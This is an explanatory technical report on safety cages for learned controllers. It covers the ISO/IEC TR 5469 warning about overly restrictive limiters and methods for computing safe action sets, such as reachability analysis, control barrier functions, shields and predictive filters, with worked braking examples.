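# Safety Cages for Learned Controllers: Limiting Actions Without Losing the Benefit of Learning

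## What is a safety cage, and why put one around a learned controller?

A safety cage is a control architecture that checks each action from a machine-learning component before it reaches the machine. The learned component proposes an action, such as a steering angle or a brake pressure. A separate and usually much simpler component, the limiter, compares that action with the set of actions considered safe in the current situation. If the proposed action is in the set, the limiter passes it on unchanged; otherwise, it substitutes a different one. Engineers have built such systems for cars, robots and aircraft, and depending on the field they call the limiter a safety filter, a shield, a safeguard or run-time assurance.

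A small limiter is attractive because people can inspect and test it far more thoroughly than a neural network. However, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), warns that simple limits on a learned component's output can make the system behave like the limiter, which would remove the reason for using a learned component.

### Controllers, states and policies

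A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a machine and sends commands back to it, usually many times a second. Cruise control, for example, compares the car's speed with the speed the driver has set and adjusts the throttle. The quantities that determine what can happen next make up the state, written $s$. For a car following another car on a motorway, the state includes its own speed, the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. The command is the action, $a$, and the rule that chooses an action for each state is the policy, $\pi$, so that $a = \pi(s)$.

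An engineer can write a policy by hand, but in a learned controller the policy is a neural network, a long formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights $\theta$, are set by training. With a safety cage, the network outputs a proposed action, and the limiter turns it into the executed action, which is what the machine does. In a well-designed cage, the two actions are the same most of the time.

### Learning from examples and learning from reward

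One way to set the weights is imitation learning, which trains the controller to copy a driver who can already do the job. It has a long history in driving. Pomerleau's early system ALVINN learned to steer from camera images and a human driver's recorded steering. NVIDIA's PilotNet later learned lane keeping the same way, using a deep network and 72 hours of recordings. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) describes both systems.

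A smaller example shows the whole procedure. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, trained a network to keep its distance on a simulated highway. The teacher was the simulator's own scripted driver, which they set to stay two seconds behind the car in front. They recorded about two hours of its driving at 50 samples a second. The network received four numbers (headway in seconds, relative speed, own speed, own acceleration) and returned one, between −1 for the brake and 1 for the accelerator. Training then adjusted the weights to shrink the average squared difference between the network's output and the teacher's pedal position $\hat y_k$ in each recorded state $s_k$:

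$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(\pi_\theta(s_k)-\hat y_k\big)^2$$

The method is weak in states that the recordings leave out. In this data set the car in front never braked harder than 2 m/s², so the network had no example of an emergency stop. Even in ordinary traffic, a small error can carry the car into a state the teacher never visited, where the next error is likely to be larger. Researchers call this distributional shift. In a well-known remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the learner drives, the teacher provides the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to the data.

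Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, only a score. After every step the controller receives a reward, $r$, from a function that the designers have written; for car following, the reward might depend on the safety distance. Training aims to raise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting less:

$$R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r(s_i,a_i)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

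Returns arrive late and vary by chance, so many algorithms train a second network to predict them. This network, the critic, approximates the value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$: the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Such a function must satisfy the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of what the policy does next:

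$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\,Q^\pi(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))\big]$$

Training the critic means reducing the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. Because the critic's own estimate appears on both sides, updating the critic also changes its target. DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), the algorithm Kuutti and colleagues used in 2021, makes training more stable by computing the right-hand side from copies of the networks that slowly track the originals.

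The critic tells the policy network, the actor, which way to change. The policy gradient in DDPG multiplies two slopes, the change in predicted return as the action changes and the change in the action as the weights change:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\big]$$

If slightly more braking would raise the predicted return, the update adjusts the weights to produce slightly more braking. Other algorithms use a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, and update it along $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,A(s,a)]$. The advantage $A$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, so better-than-average actions become more likely. Both kinds of update require the learner to tell good proposals from bad ones by their results. A limiter can remove that information by turning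 different proposals into the same executed action.

The two families also differ in which experience they can use. An on-policy algorithm learns from actions its current policy has just taken, then discards the data, while an off-policy algorithm can learn from actions another policy chose. DDPG is off-policy. It adds random noise to the actor's output to explore, stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory, and trains on random batches from it. This matters for a cage because when the limiter intervenes, the executed action did not come from the policy. An off-policy algorithm can still learn from that action, but an on-policy algorithm strictly cannot unless the designer treats the limiter as part of the environment.

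### Why testing alone does not settle the matter

Conventional software has to pass checks that assume a person wrote the rules. For cars, the main standard is ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on verifying learned systems and held a series of workshops with Swedish automotive experts. They concluded that the standard largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks, and that two of the techniques it demands, source code review and exhaustive coverage testing, do not apply to them. A reviewer can follow a line such as "brake if the gap is under 20 metres", but cannot read a rule off hundreds of millions of weights. Coverage testing checks that the tests have run every part of the program, but a few inputs are enough to run every line of the code that evaluates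 a network, so full coverage is very little evidence of how the network will handle untested inputs.

The remaining option is to drive the car and count failures. Suppose crashes happen at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $\lambda$ is about $3/T$. So after $T$ hours without a crash, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below $3/T$. In 2019, Kuutti and colleagues ran each test for ten simulated hours, which could at best rule out rates above 0.3 an hour, or one crash every three hours and twenty minutes. Showing that the rate is below one crash per million hours takes three million hours without a crash.

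Even that figure holds only if the test hours resemble the hours in service. TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), likewise notes in its clause on statistical evaluation that testing gives no hard upper bound on the error rate, only a confidence interval for a given distribution of inputs. If the network keeps learning through retraining, its behaviour moves away from what its engineers tested, and the count of clean hours effectively has to start again.

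### Moving the burden of proof to the limiter

A cage changes what the designer has to prove. If the cage stops every dangerous action, the network's mistakes can't cause harm, although it may still drive badly. Kuutti and colleagues wrote in 2019 that engineers can relax the validation requirements on the network, provided they can validate the cage with high assurance.

Their cage for highway driving, in the version of 2021, is short enough to give almost in full. It computes two quantities. Time headway, $TH$, is the gap divided by the car's own speed; time to collision, $TTC$, is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. From the headway comes a minimum braking value between 0 and 1:

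$$b_{TH}=\begin{cases}0 & TH>1.6\\ 1-0.5\,TH & 1.0<TH\le 1.6\\ 1.5-TH & 0.5<TH\le 1.0\\ 1 & TH\le 0.5\end{cases}$$

A second rule of the same form requires braking when the time to collision falls below 2.5 seconds, rising to full braking at one second. The car applies the largest of the network's proposal and the two minimums. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 27 metres behind another that is 5 m/s slower. The headway is 0.9 seconds, so the first rule requires braking of 0.6. The time to collision is 5.4 seconds, so the second requires none. The limiter would raise a proposal of 0.2 to 0.6 but would not change a proposal of 0.8.

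Anyone can verify that this rule never reduces braking as the gap shrinks. Reading the weights of the 2019 network doesn't establish any such property, even though the network was tiny by current standards, with three layers of fifty neurons and about 5,400 weights.

A rule can be easy to read and still not be enough to keep the car safe. Kuutti and colleagues chose the thresholds to catch potential collisions in time while keeping unnecessary interventions low, but they did not derive them from a proof that the car can always stop. Neither formula includes road friction, so the same braking value may be enough on dry asphalt but too little on a wet surface. The limiter also relies on a correct measurement of the gap. Safety now depends on the thresholds, the brakes and the sensors, which engineers still have to verify but have methods for verifying.

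### From emergency stops to software cages

Engineers separated performance from safety long before neural networks. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, is based on safety functions, each of which achieves or maintains a safe state of the equipment for a specific hazardous event. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft of TR 5469, gives the emergency stop and the protective stop as examples. The ordinary control system runs the machine, and the safety function intervenes when a particular danger arises. An extension of this idea is to hand control to a simple, trusted backup controller instead of cutting the power. Engineers in robotics and aerospace had also limited the outputs of controllers that they could not fully validate in advance.

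*Safe automotive software* (Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues, 2011) introduced the idea to car software as adaptive software safety cages. ISO 26262 was about to take effect, and driver assistance systems used algorithms so complex that certification could be impossible. The paper proposed a reference architecture in which cages, supported by data from several sensors, would make it possible to use formal verification (mathematical proof about a program) and so reduce the safety requirements on the control system inside. Adler and colleagues later designed five cages based on ISO 26262's integrity levels, which grade a hazard by how often people encounter it, how well a driver can control it and how severe the outcome would be. One of the cages constrained acceleration when a slower vehicle was close in front.

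By 2019, researchers were applying the term "safety cage" to neural networks in two senses. In this report, it means a limit on what the machine does. Kuutti and colleagues put a cage of this kind around the pedal commands of a driving network, and in 2021 they also used one to guide the network during training. The other kind guards against errors in how a system perceives the road. Borg and colleagues recommended safety cage architectures to the car industry for networks that interpret camera images. *SMILE II*, the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova's record of a follow-up project that ran from 2017 to 2019, likewise describes a cage that helps a vehicle's perception system make reliable decisions.

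### The warning in ISO/IEC TR 5469

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in the development of safety functions. The safety cage belongs to the second. Egawa and Mariani list it as one of three architectural patterns. The other two are a backup function that takes over when it detects an unsafe condition, and a set of redundant learned components whose outputs the system compares or combines.

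Clause 10.2.3 (page 33 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition) describes a supervisory module that can hold an AI system within a predefined safe envelope. The designer has to determine this envelope as a subset of the action space, and its limits should be "minimally restrictive" on the safe behaviour of the learned component. According to the clause, simple limits on the output "overly inhibit" the component, "resulting in behaviour that mimics the limiter itself", which negates the benefit of having a learned component.

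The wording could mean two things. The first is that if the limits on a finished system are so tight that most proposals fall outside them, the executed action is usually the limit value, and any controller behind the limiter would produce nearly the same behaviour. The second is that a network trained behind a crude limiter may end up reproducing the limiter's rule, or may never learn anything better. The first claim follows almost directly from how a limiter works, while the second is an empirical claim about learning algorithms. The clause gives no experiment, derivation or reference for either, although it cites literature for the barrier methods that follow, so the warning rests on the expert committee's authority.

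In the first of the text's two drawings, an intelligent controller sends its output through a conventional safety function, which calculates upper and lower bounds for the current input and keeps the output between them. If the bounds never change, this is a clamp, the crudest kind of limiter. The committee considers even input-dependent bounds unsuitable for most systems with dynamics, meaning systems whose state takes time to respond to a command. For example, a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 40 metres away, no limit on the accelerator will help, because it is already too late to stop.

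The second drawing shows states instead of outputs, with a barrier that keeps the system in a safe region and out of an unsafe one. The method is to find an invariant safe set, which is a set of states where some available action always keeps the system inside the set. The limiter then needs to override the learned controller only near the edge. According to the clause, such sets tend to be conservative because the method does not actively steer the system back towards safer regions. The committee therefore describes barrier functions as detectors, which switch in a conventional stabilising controller where one is available.

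In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that the general picture of AI in TR 5469 does not fit control at all. In that picture, a "model" holds the learned knowledge, and an "algorithm" of ordinary software queries it, for instance to make a prediction. But in the adaptive flight controller that NASA tested on a modified F-15, a neural network helped to produce the commands for the control surfaces, so a wrong command could directly cause harm. Ladkin concludes that any safety function must sit between such a controller and the actuators. He does not discuss the warning about simple limits. His objection applies more to TR 5469's earlier description of AI systems than to clause 10.2.3, whose first drawing puts the limiter in that same position. Adaptive controllers make a good case for a cage, since a proof about the limiter that assumes nothing about the network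 stays valid when the network's weights change.

Ladkin also explains that a technical report is purely informative, so nobody has to comply with it, but courts and other outside bodies treat such documents as a guide to good practice. A joint working group of the ISO and IEC committees on AI and functional safety is turning the report into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, which will have more force. Part 1 will contain requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards institute DIN. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, is a volume of application examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. All three parts keep conventional safety functions around AI systems in their scope. The published descriptions cover only scope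 and timetable, so it is unclear whether the specifications will keep the warning. If Part 1 made the warning a requirement, a manufacturer claiming conformity might have to show that its limiter is no tighter than necessary.

Road vehicles have their own document, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It works alongside ISO 26262 and, for functions with complex sensors, ISO 21448. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), PAS 8800 adapts the ISO 26262 development cycle by allocating AI-related safety requirements to the AI system itself. It is a parallel effort to TR 5469, not a revision of it, and the public outlines don't show whether it contains anything like the warning. In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed proposals for two further parts among its new work items, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements.

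## How is the set of safe actions worked out?

TR 5469 leaves the designer to determine the safe envelope. A limiter must forbid more than the actions that cause immediate failure, because a car that hasn't hit anything yet may already be too close to an obstacle to stop in time. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the underlying problem of safety-critical control is that actions which appear to violate no constraint now can still steer a system into states where a catastrophic failure is unavoidable. A limiter therefore has to check whether the machine could still avoid failure from the state an action leads to.

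### Failure sets, invariant sets and safe actions

The designer begins with the failure set, $\mathcal F$, which contains the states that must never occur. These states need not involve physical damage. For two aircraft en route, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) includes every state in which the aircraft are less than five miles apart horizontally, the separation mandated by the US Federal Aviation Administration. A margin function $g(s)$, such as the signed distance to an obstacle, usually describes the set. It is negative inside the set and zero or positive everywhere else.

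In some states outside $\mathcal F$, failure is already unavoidable. To exclude them, the designer looks for an invariant safe set, $\Omega$, which is a set of states outside $\mathcal F$ where some action always keeps the system in the set. A system that starts in $\Omega$ can therefore stay safe forever. For example, the states in which a car is stopped in front of the obstacle form a small invariant set, because the car can stay where it is. Any union of invariant safe sets is also an invariant safe set, so there is a largest one, $\Omega^*$, which contains every state from which the system can be guaranteed to stay out of $\mathcal F$.

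The safe action set follows directly. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define it for each state $s$ in $\Omega^*$ as

$$\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)=\{a:\ \text{every possible next state lies in }\Omega^*\}$$

The words "every possible" exclude an action from the set even if it has only one chance in a million of taking the system out of $\Omega^*$. The definition needs to cover only the next step because $\Omega^*$ already accounts for all later steps. Any smaller invariant set can replace $\Omega^*$ and keep the machine just as safe, but the limiter will then forbid some actions it could have allowed.

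### A worked example: braking for an obstacle

Suppose a car is $d$ metres from a stationary obstacle and travelling towards it at $v$ metres per second. It can accelerate at anything between −6 and +3 m/s², and its controller chooses a new acceleration every 0.5 seconds and holds it until the next choice. The failure set is $d<0$. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs $v^2/(2\cdot 6)$ metres to stop, so it can avoid the obstacle exactly when

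$$v^2\le 2\cdot 6\cdot d=12d$$

To find the safe actions, we apply an acceleration $a$ for half a second and test the state that results. The new speed is $v'=v+0.5a$ and the new distance is $d'=d-0.5v-0.125a$. The action is safe if $v'^2\le 12d'$, which gives

$$(v+0.5a)^2\le 12\,(d-0.5v-0.125a)$$

$$0.25a^2+(v+1.5)\,a+v^2+6v-12d\le 0$$

At $d=75$ and $v=20$ the left-hand side is $0.25a^2+21.5a-380$. Even at full acceleration, $a=3$, it is about −313, so every action is safe. At $v=28$ the condition becomes $0.25a^2+29.5a+52\le 0$, or, multiplied by four, $a^2+118a+208\le 0$. The roots are $-59\pm\sqrt{3273}$, or about −116.2 and −1.79. The car can't brake harder than 6 m/s², so the safe actions range from −6 to about −1.79 m/s².

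The same calculation for other speeds, all at 75 metres, gives the following limits.

| Speed (m/s) | Highest safe acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3 (every action is safe) |
| 26 | 2.42 |
| 27 | 0.31 |
| 28 | −1.79 |
| 29 | −3.89 |
| 30 | −6 (only full braking is safe) |
| 31 | no safe action |

The limit goes from allowing everything to allowing only full braking over a range of little more than 4 m/s. A clamp cannot reproduce this because it has the same bounds in every state. With a fixed upper bound of −1.79, the car could never speed up, and with one of +3, it could hit the obstacle.

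The set is also invariant. Under full braking, $v'^2-12d'$ equals $v^2-12d$, so a car that starts inside the set stays inside it until it stops. If a car at 28 m/s instead holds its speed for half a second, it has 61 metres left but needs 65.3 metres to stop. It has not yet hit the obstacle, but it will do so at 7.2 m/s or more, whatever the controller does.

This example has a formula because it has only two state variables and the best emergency manoeuvre is obvious. For most machines nobody can write down such a formula, so a computer has to find the set or a usable part of it.

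### Shields from finite models

The calculation is simplest when the machine has a finite number of states. Imagine a toy car some whole number of cells from a wall. At each step the controller can change the speed by one cell per step or leave it alone, and the car then moves that many cells. The top speed is three. An algorithm starts with all the states in which the car has not hit the wall and deletes those from which it cannot stay in the remaining set:

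1. At speed 3, the shortest possible next move is two cells, so the algorithm deletes the states with zero or one cell left. At speed 2, the shortest move is one cell, so it deletes the state with none left.
2. At speed 3 with two cells left, the car can only avoid the wall by slowing to speed 2, and this leaves no cells. Step 1 deleted that state, so the algorithm deletes this one too.
3. The next pass finds nothing to delete, and the algorithm stops.

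The remaining states form the largest invariant safe set. To be in it, the car needs at least three cells at speed 3 and at least one at speed 2. An action is safe in a given state if every state it could lead to is in this set. Every pass but the last deletes at least one state, so the procedure always finishes.

A limiter made this way is usually called a shield. Oh and colleagues distinguish shields, which engineers derive from finite-state abstractions of a system, from filters that work directly on its continuous states. Shields can do more than keep the system out of certain states, because the designer can write the requirement in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, as in "always, after a red signal, do not move until a green one". Whether the car may move depends on which signal came last, so the computer turns the rule into a small automaton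 with two memory states, combines it with the model of the car, and runs the same deletion procedure on the result.

The designer has to list every state that could follow each action in each state. With that list, the shield can enforce the rule forever while blocking only actions after which it could no longer guarantee the rule. For a real car, the designer first has to divide distance and speed into cells. Each cell covers a range of states, and an action must be safe in all of them to be allowed, so coarse cells make the shield block some safe actions. The guarantee holds for the real car only if the list includes everything the car could do.

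The number of cells is the main obstacle. Dividing distance into 200 intervals and speed into 40 gives 8,000 cells, a trivial number. Adding a second vehicle with its own distance and speed multiplies this by 8,000, to 64 million, and a third brings it to 512 billion.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set for a machine with continuous states. Instead of labelling each state safe or unsafe, it assigns a number to it. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) defines this value function as the best achievable result for the worst moment of the future. With the margin $g$ from above,

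$$V(s)=\sup_{a(\cdot)}\ \min_{\tau}\ g\big(s(\tau)\big)$$

The inner part is the smallest margin along one trajectory, and the outer part is the largest that this smallest margin can be made by choosing the controls. If $V(s)\ge 0$, some way of controlling the machine avoids failure throughout. In the braking example, the margin is the distance $d$ and the best control is full braking, so $V=d-v^2/12$. At 75 metres and 28 m/s, $V$ is 9.7, so the car can stop with 9.7 metres to spare. At the same distance and 31 m/s, $V$ is −5.1.

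The method can also handle disturbances, such as wind, a slippery road or another driver. Bansal and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the controller maximises the margin and the disturbance minimises it. The disturbance can depend on the controller's choice at every instant, so the answer holds in the worst case. Suppose the road surface could reduce full braking from 6 m/s² to as little as 5 m/s². The safe set shrinks to $v^2\le 10d$, and the fastest safe speed at 75 metres falls from 30 to 27.4 m/s.

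To compute $V$, a program starts from the margin at the end of a chosen period and works backwards in time. If $w$ is the disturbance and $\dot s=f(s,a,w)$ describes how the state changes, the value function solves

$$\min\Big\{g(s)-V,\ \ \partial_t V+\max_a\min_w \nabla V\cdot f(s,a,w)\Big\}=0$$

The value equals the present margin if the present is the worst moment. Otherwise, the value changes along the trajectory that the two players' best choices produce. The slope $\nabla V$ also provides an emergency controller, since the best action is the one that raises $V$ fastest against the worst disturbance.

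The method requires a model of the machine, its action limits and a bound on the disturbance. It gives the largest safe set for that model, apart from numerical error, and can represent sets of any shape. The standard way to solve the equation is on a grid. With 100 points for each state variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the braking car's two variables, a trillion for a system with six, and $10^{20}$ for one with ten.

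Researchers have found ways around this for some systems. Bansal and colleagues describe splitting the dynamics into smaller subsystems and solving each separately, which produced sets for quadrotor models with six and ten state variables. When a system does not split cleanly, treating the variables that connect the parts as disturbances still gives a valid set, but a smaller one. These techniques help only when the equations have suitable structure. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (July 2026) still gave dimensionality as the limit on the method's practical use.

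### Control barrier functions

A designer who does not need the largest safe set can propose a smaller one and prove that it is invariant. In the 1940s, Nagumo showed that it is enough to check the edge of the set, because a system that never moves outwards there can never leave. Control barrier functions extend this test to the interior, so a limiter can slow the system as it approaches the edge instead of acting only once it gets there.

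Let $h(s)$ be a smooth function that is zero or positive exactly on the proposed safe set, and let the machine obey $\dot s=f(s)+B(s)a$, where $f$ describes what happens without any input and $B$ describes the effect of the action. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call $h$ a control barrier function if in every state some available action satisfies

$$\nabla h(s)\cdot f(s)+\nabla h(s)\cdot B(s)\,a\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(s)\big)$$

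The first term is the rate at which the safety margin $h$ would change with no input, and the second is the change the action causes. The right-hand side is the fastest loss of margin the designer will accept. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases from there, so the machine may lose margin quickly when it has plenty, but must stop losing it at the edge. The safe actions are those that satisfy the inequality. If the controller always picks a safe action, and its output changes smoothly enough with the state, the system stays in the set. Ames and colleagues also prove that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly outside, these actions bring it back.

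For the braking car we can use $h=12d-v^2$ and $\alpha(h)=\kappa h$. The distance changes at the rate $-v$ and the speed at the rate $a$, so the first term is $-12v$ and the next is $-2va$. Solving for $a$ gives

$$a\le -6+\frac{\kappa\,(12d-v^2)}{2v}$$

At 75 metres and 28 m/s, the acceleration can be at most −3.93 m/s² with $\kappa=1$ and −1.86 m/s² with $\kappa=2$. At 30 m/s the fraction is zero, so only full braking is allowed for any $\kappa$.

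With $\kappa=4$, the limit at 28 m/s would be +2.29 m/s². This is correct for a controller that can react at every instant, but ours has to hold its choice for half a second and would leave the safe set before it could change it. A version for controllers that act in steps, given in *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023), avoids this problem by comparing the margin now with the margin at the next step:

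$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0\le\eta\le 1$$

With $\eta=1$, the only requirement is that the next state is safe, which reproduces the limit of −1.79. With $\eta=0.5$, the car may lose at most half its margin in a step, and the limit is −3.85.

Checking the inequality takes little computation even for complicated machines, because in each state it is linear in the action. Finding $h$ is harder. The distance $d$ alone doesn't work, since its rate of change is $-v$ and contains no acceleration for the limiter to restrict. Ames and colleagues describe an extension that also uses higher derivatives, but it does not by itself ensure that the brakes are strong enough. For cruise control they use $h=d-\tau v$, which keeps a minimum time headway of $\tau$ seconds. This works behind a vehicle moving at a similar speed. In front of a stationary obstacle, it requires an acceleration of $-v/\tau$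 or less at the edge of the set. With a headway of 1.6 seconds and a speed of 28 m/s, that is −17.5 m/s², almost three times what the brakes can deliver, so the set is not invariant.

A computer can search for $h$ if the dynamics are polynomials. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can never be negative, so the program looks for an $h$ whose required inequalities can all be written in this form. Efficient solvers cannot handle the products of unknowns in this search, so the program fixes some unknowns, solves for the others, and then swaps them. Ames and colleagues report that this has produced barrier functions for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. The number of variables again limits the method, since a polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 1,001 in ten. The search may also fail to find a barrier function even where one exists.

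### Simulating a backup controller

Many machines already have a reasonable emergency manoeuvre, such as braking in lane or hovering on the spot. A state is safe if the manoeuvre works from it, which a simulation can check while the machine is running. This check needs a backup controller to perform the manoeuvre, a model of the machine, and a small terminal set of states in which the backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely, such as a car at rest. At each step, the limiter simulates the proposed action for one interval and then the backup controller. The action is safe if the simulated machine reaches the terminal set within a fixed time without entering the failure set.

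Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, use the term "recoverable set" for the states from which the backup controller succeeds. With full braking as the backup controller, the recoverable set of our car is exactly $v^2\le 12d$, provided the simulation runs long enough. If the designer instead chooses gentler braking at 3 m/s², the set shrinks to $v^2\le 6d$. At 75 metres and 20 m/s, the limiter would then accept only accelerations of about −0.48 m/s² or less, although every action is safe there.

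Kim and colleagues compare three uses of the same idea. Model predictive shielding makes the check just described, which simulates a switch to the backup controller after one interval. A backup control barrier function takes the smallest margin along the simulated manoeuvre as $h$ and applies the barrier inequality to it. Gatekeeper tries many switching times and accepts the learned controller if any of them gives a safe trajectory, so it accepts everything that model predictive shielding accepts. It sometimes accepts more, because a backup manoeuvre that would fail now may work a few seconds later.

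In one simulation, a robot had to cross a corridor in which a faster obstacle kept passing, with one side pocket to hide in. Gatekeeper left the original controller in charge for 87.5 per cent of the steps, compared with 55.3 per cent for model predictive shielding and 28.8 per cent for the backup barrier function. The robot reached its goal with gatekeeper, but with the other two methods it kept retreating to the pocket and never arrived. These are averages over five trials in a scenario that suits gatekeeper, and one of the paper's authors helped to develop gatekeeper. The theorem that gatekeeper accepts at least as much as model predictive shielding does not depend on the scenario. However, gatekeeper has to simulate the learned controller several seconds ahead, so its check is only as reliable as its prediction of what that controller will do.

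The number of state variables matters much less here than on a grid, because the limiter simulates a few trajectories instead of covering the whole state space. In a highway simulation with an eight-variable car model, model predictive shielding took 2.6 milliseconds per decision on average, and the parallel version of gatekeeper took 3.0. A grid for the same model, with 100 points per variable, would have $10^{16}$ points. The guarantee holds only for the simulated model. Uncertainty about other road users requires simulating more possible futures, and in dense traffic it may also be hard to design one manoeuvre that works in enough situations.

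### Searching for a safe plan at each step

A predictive safety filter removes the need for a fixed manoeuvre by looking for a new one every time. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set this up as an optimisation problem. For a proposed action $a$, the filter looks for a sequence of $N$ actions that begins with $a$ and satisfies

$$s_{i+1}=f(s_i,a_i),\qquad s_i\notin\mathcal F,\qquad a_i\in\mathcal A,\qquad s_N\in\Omega_f$$

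The plan must follow the model, avoid failure, stay within the machine's action limits and end in a terminal safe set $\Omega_f$. If a plan starting with $a$ meets these conditions, $a$ is safe; if not, the filter looks for a plan that starts with an action as close to $a$ as possible. The safe set doesn't have to be specified in advance. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) explains that it consists of the states for which the planning problem has a solution.

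The filter keeps its last successful plan. If it can't find a new one at the next step, the machine carries out the rest of the old plan until it reaches the terminal set, then switches to a controller that is known to work there. One successful plan is therefore enough to keep the machine safe from then on, provided that the model is correct.

A smaller terminal set generally requires a longer plan. Suppose the terminal set for our car contains only states in which it has stopped, and the filter plans six steps, or three seconds, ahead. The car can lose at most 18 m/s in that time, so at 20 m/s no plan reaches the terminal set and the filter accepts no action, even with 75 metres of free road. Eleven steps are enough for both speeds in the worked example. With $v^2\le 12d$ as the terminal set, one step would be enough, but someone must already have worked out from which states the car can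 stop in time.

The drawback of this method is that the filter has limited time to solve the problem before the next action is due. For nonlinear machines, the solver may also fail to find a plan even when one exists. The problem grows with the number of state variables and the length of the plan, though far more slowly than it would on a grid.

If the model is uncertain, Wabersich and Zeilinger surround the planned trajectory with a tube that contains the real trajectory with a chosen probability, and require the whole tube to stay within the limits. The tube widens with every step, so a poor model leaves less room for a plan. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they note that small deviations from the assumptions can leave the filter with no solution. They add a softened version of the problem that always has a solution and leads the system back to states where the original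 filter works.

### Sets learned from data

All these methods need a model, and most work poorly when there are many variables. Learning can help with both problems by estimating the model or the safe set itself.

A common way to learn the model is to keep the known physics and fit only the remainder (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Learning in Robotics*). The safe set then has to allow for the error in the fit. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists what this requires for each type of model. Linear regression can provide a hard bound on the error if the designer knows the form of the equations. A Gaussian process, which predicts a range of likely values instead of a single one, requires a prior assumption about how smoothly the machine's behaviour varies, and usually gives a guarantee that holds with some probability. Bayesian regression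 underestimates its error if the designer has chosen the wrong form. Model-free reinforcement learning gives no guarantee of its own. More data reduces the error only if the model's assumptions hold.

The strength of a probabilistic safety guarantee depends on whether the probability applies to each time step or to all steps together. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with probability $p$, and constraints that training merely encourages. Their $p$ applies to each time step separately. A controller that acts every half second takes 7,200 steps an hour. If it satisfies its constraint with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of an hour without a violation is less than one in a thousand. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 definition is much stronger, because their probability covers all steps together.

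Researchers can learn the set directly by replacing the grid in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability with a neural network. The DeepReach method trains a network to satisfy the reachability equation at sampled points, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on it to approximate safe sets in high dimensions. According to Oh and colleagues, neural approximations have extended reachability-based limiters to problems the older numerical tools could not handle, including robot walking, air traffic control and high-speed car racing.

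The drawback is that $V\ge 0$ alone no longer proves that a state is safe. If a network overestimates the value for our car by one metre, 30.2 m/s at 75 metres will pass the test, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s even under full braking. A designer who knew that the error was never more than a metre could require $V\ge 1$ instead and recover the guarantee. Proving such a bound for every state is hard, and a low average error in training does not establish it.

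Reinforcement learning offers another route, which *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys. In discrete time, the smallest margin of the whole future is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next state onwards:

$$V(s)=\min\big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\big\}$$

This resembles the Bellman equation, with a minimum in place of a sum, so a critic can learn it from experience. But the equation also has false solutions, such as any constant below the lowest possible margin, and a learner that starts at one will stay there. Discounting the future, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, can remove the false solutions, but it also changes the values, so the line between safe and unsafe may move. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* addresses the problem of keeping the meaning of the safe set while using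 an equation that a learner can solve.

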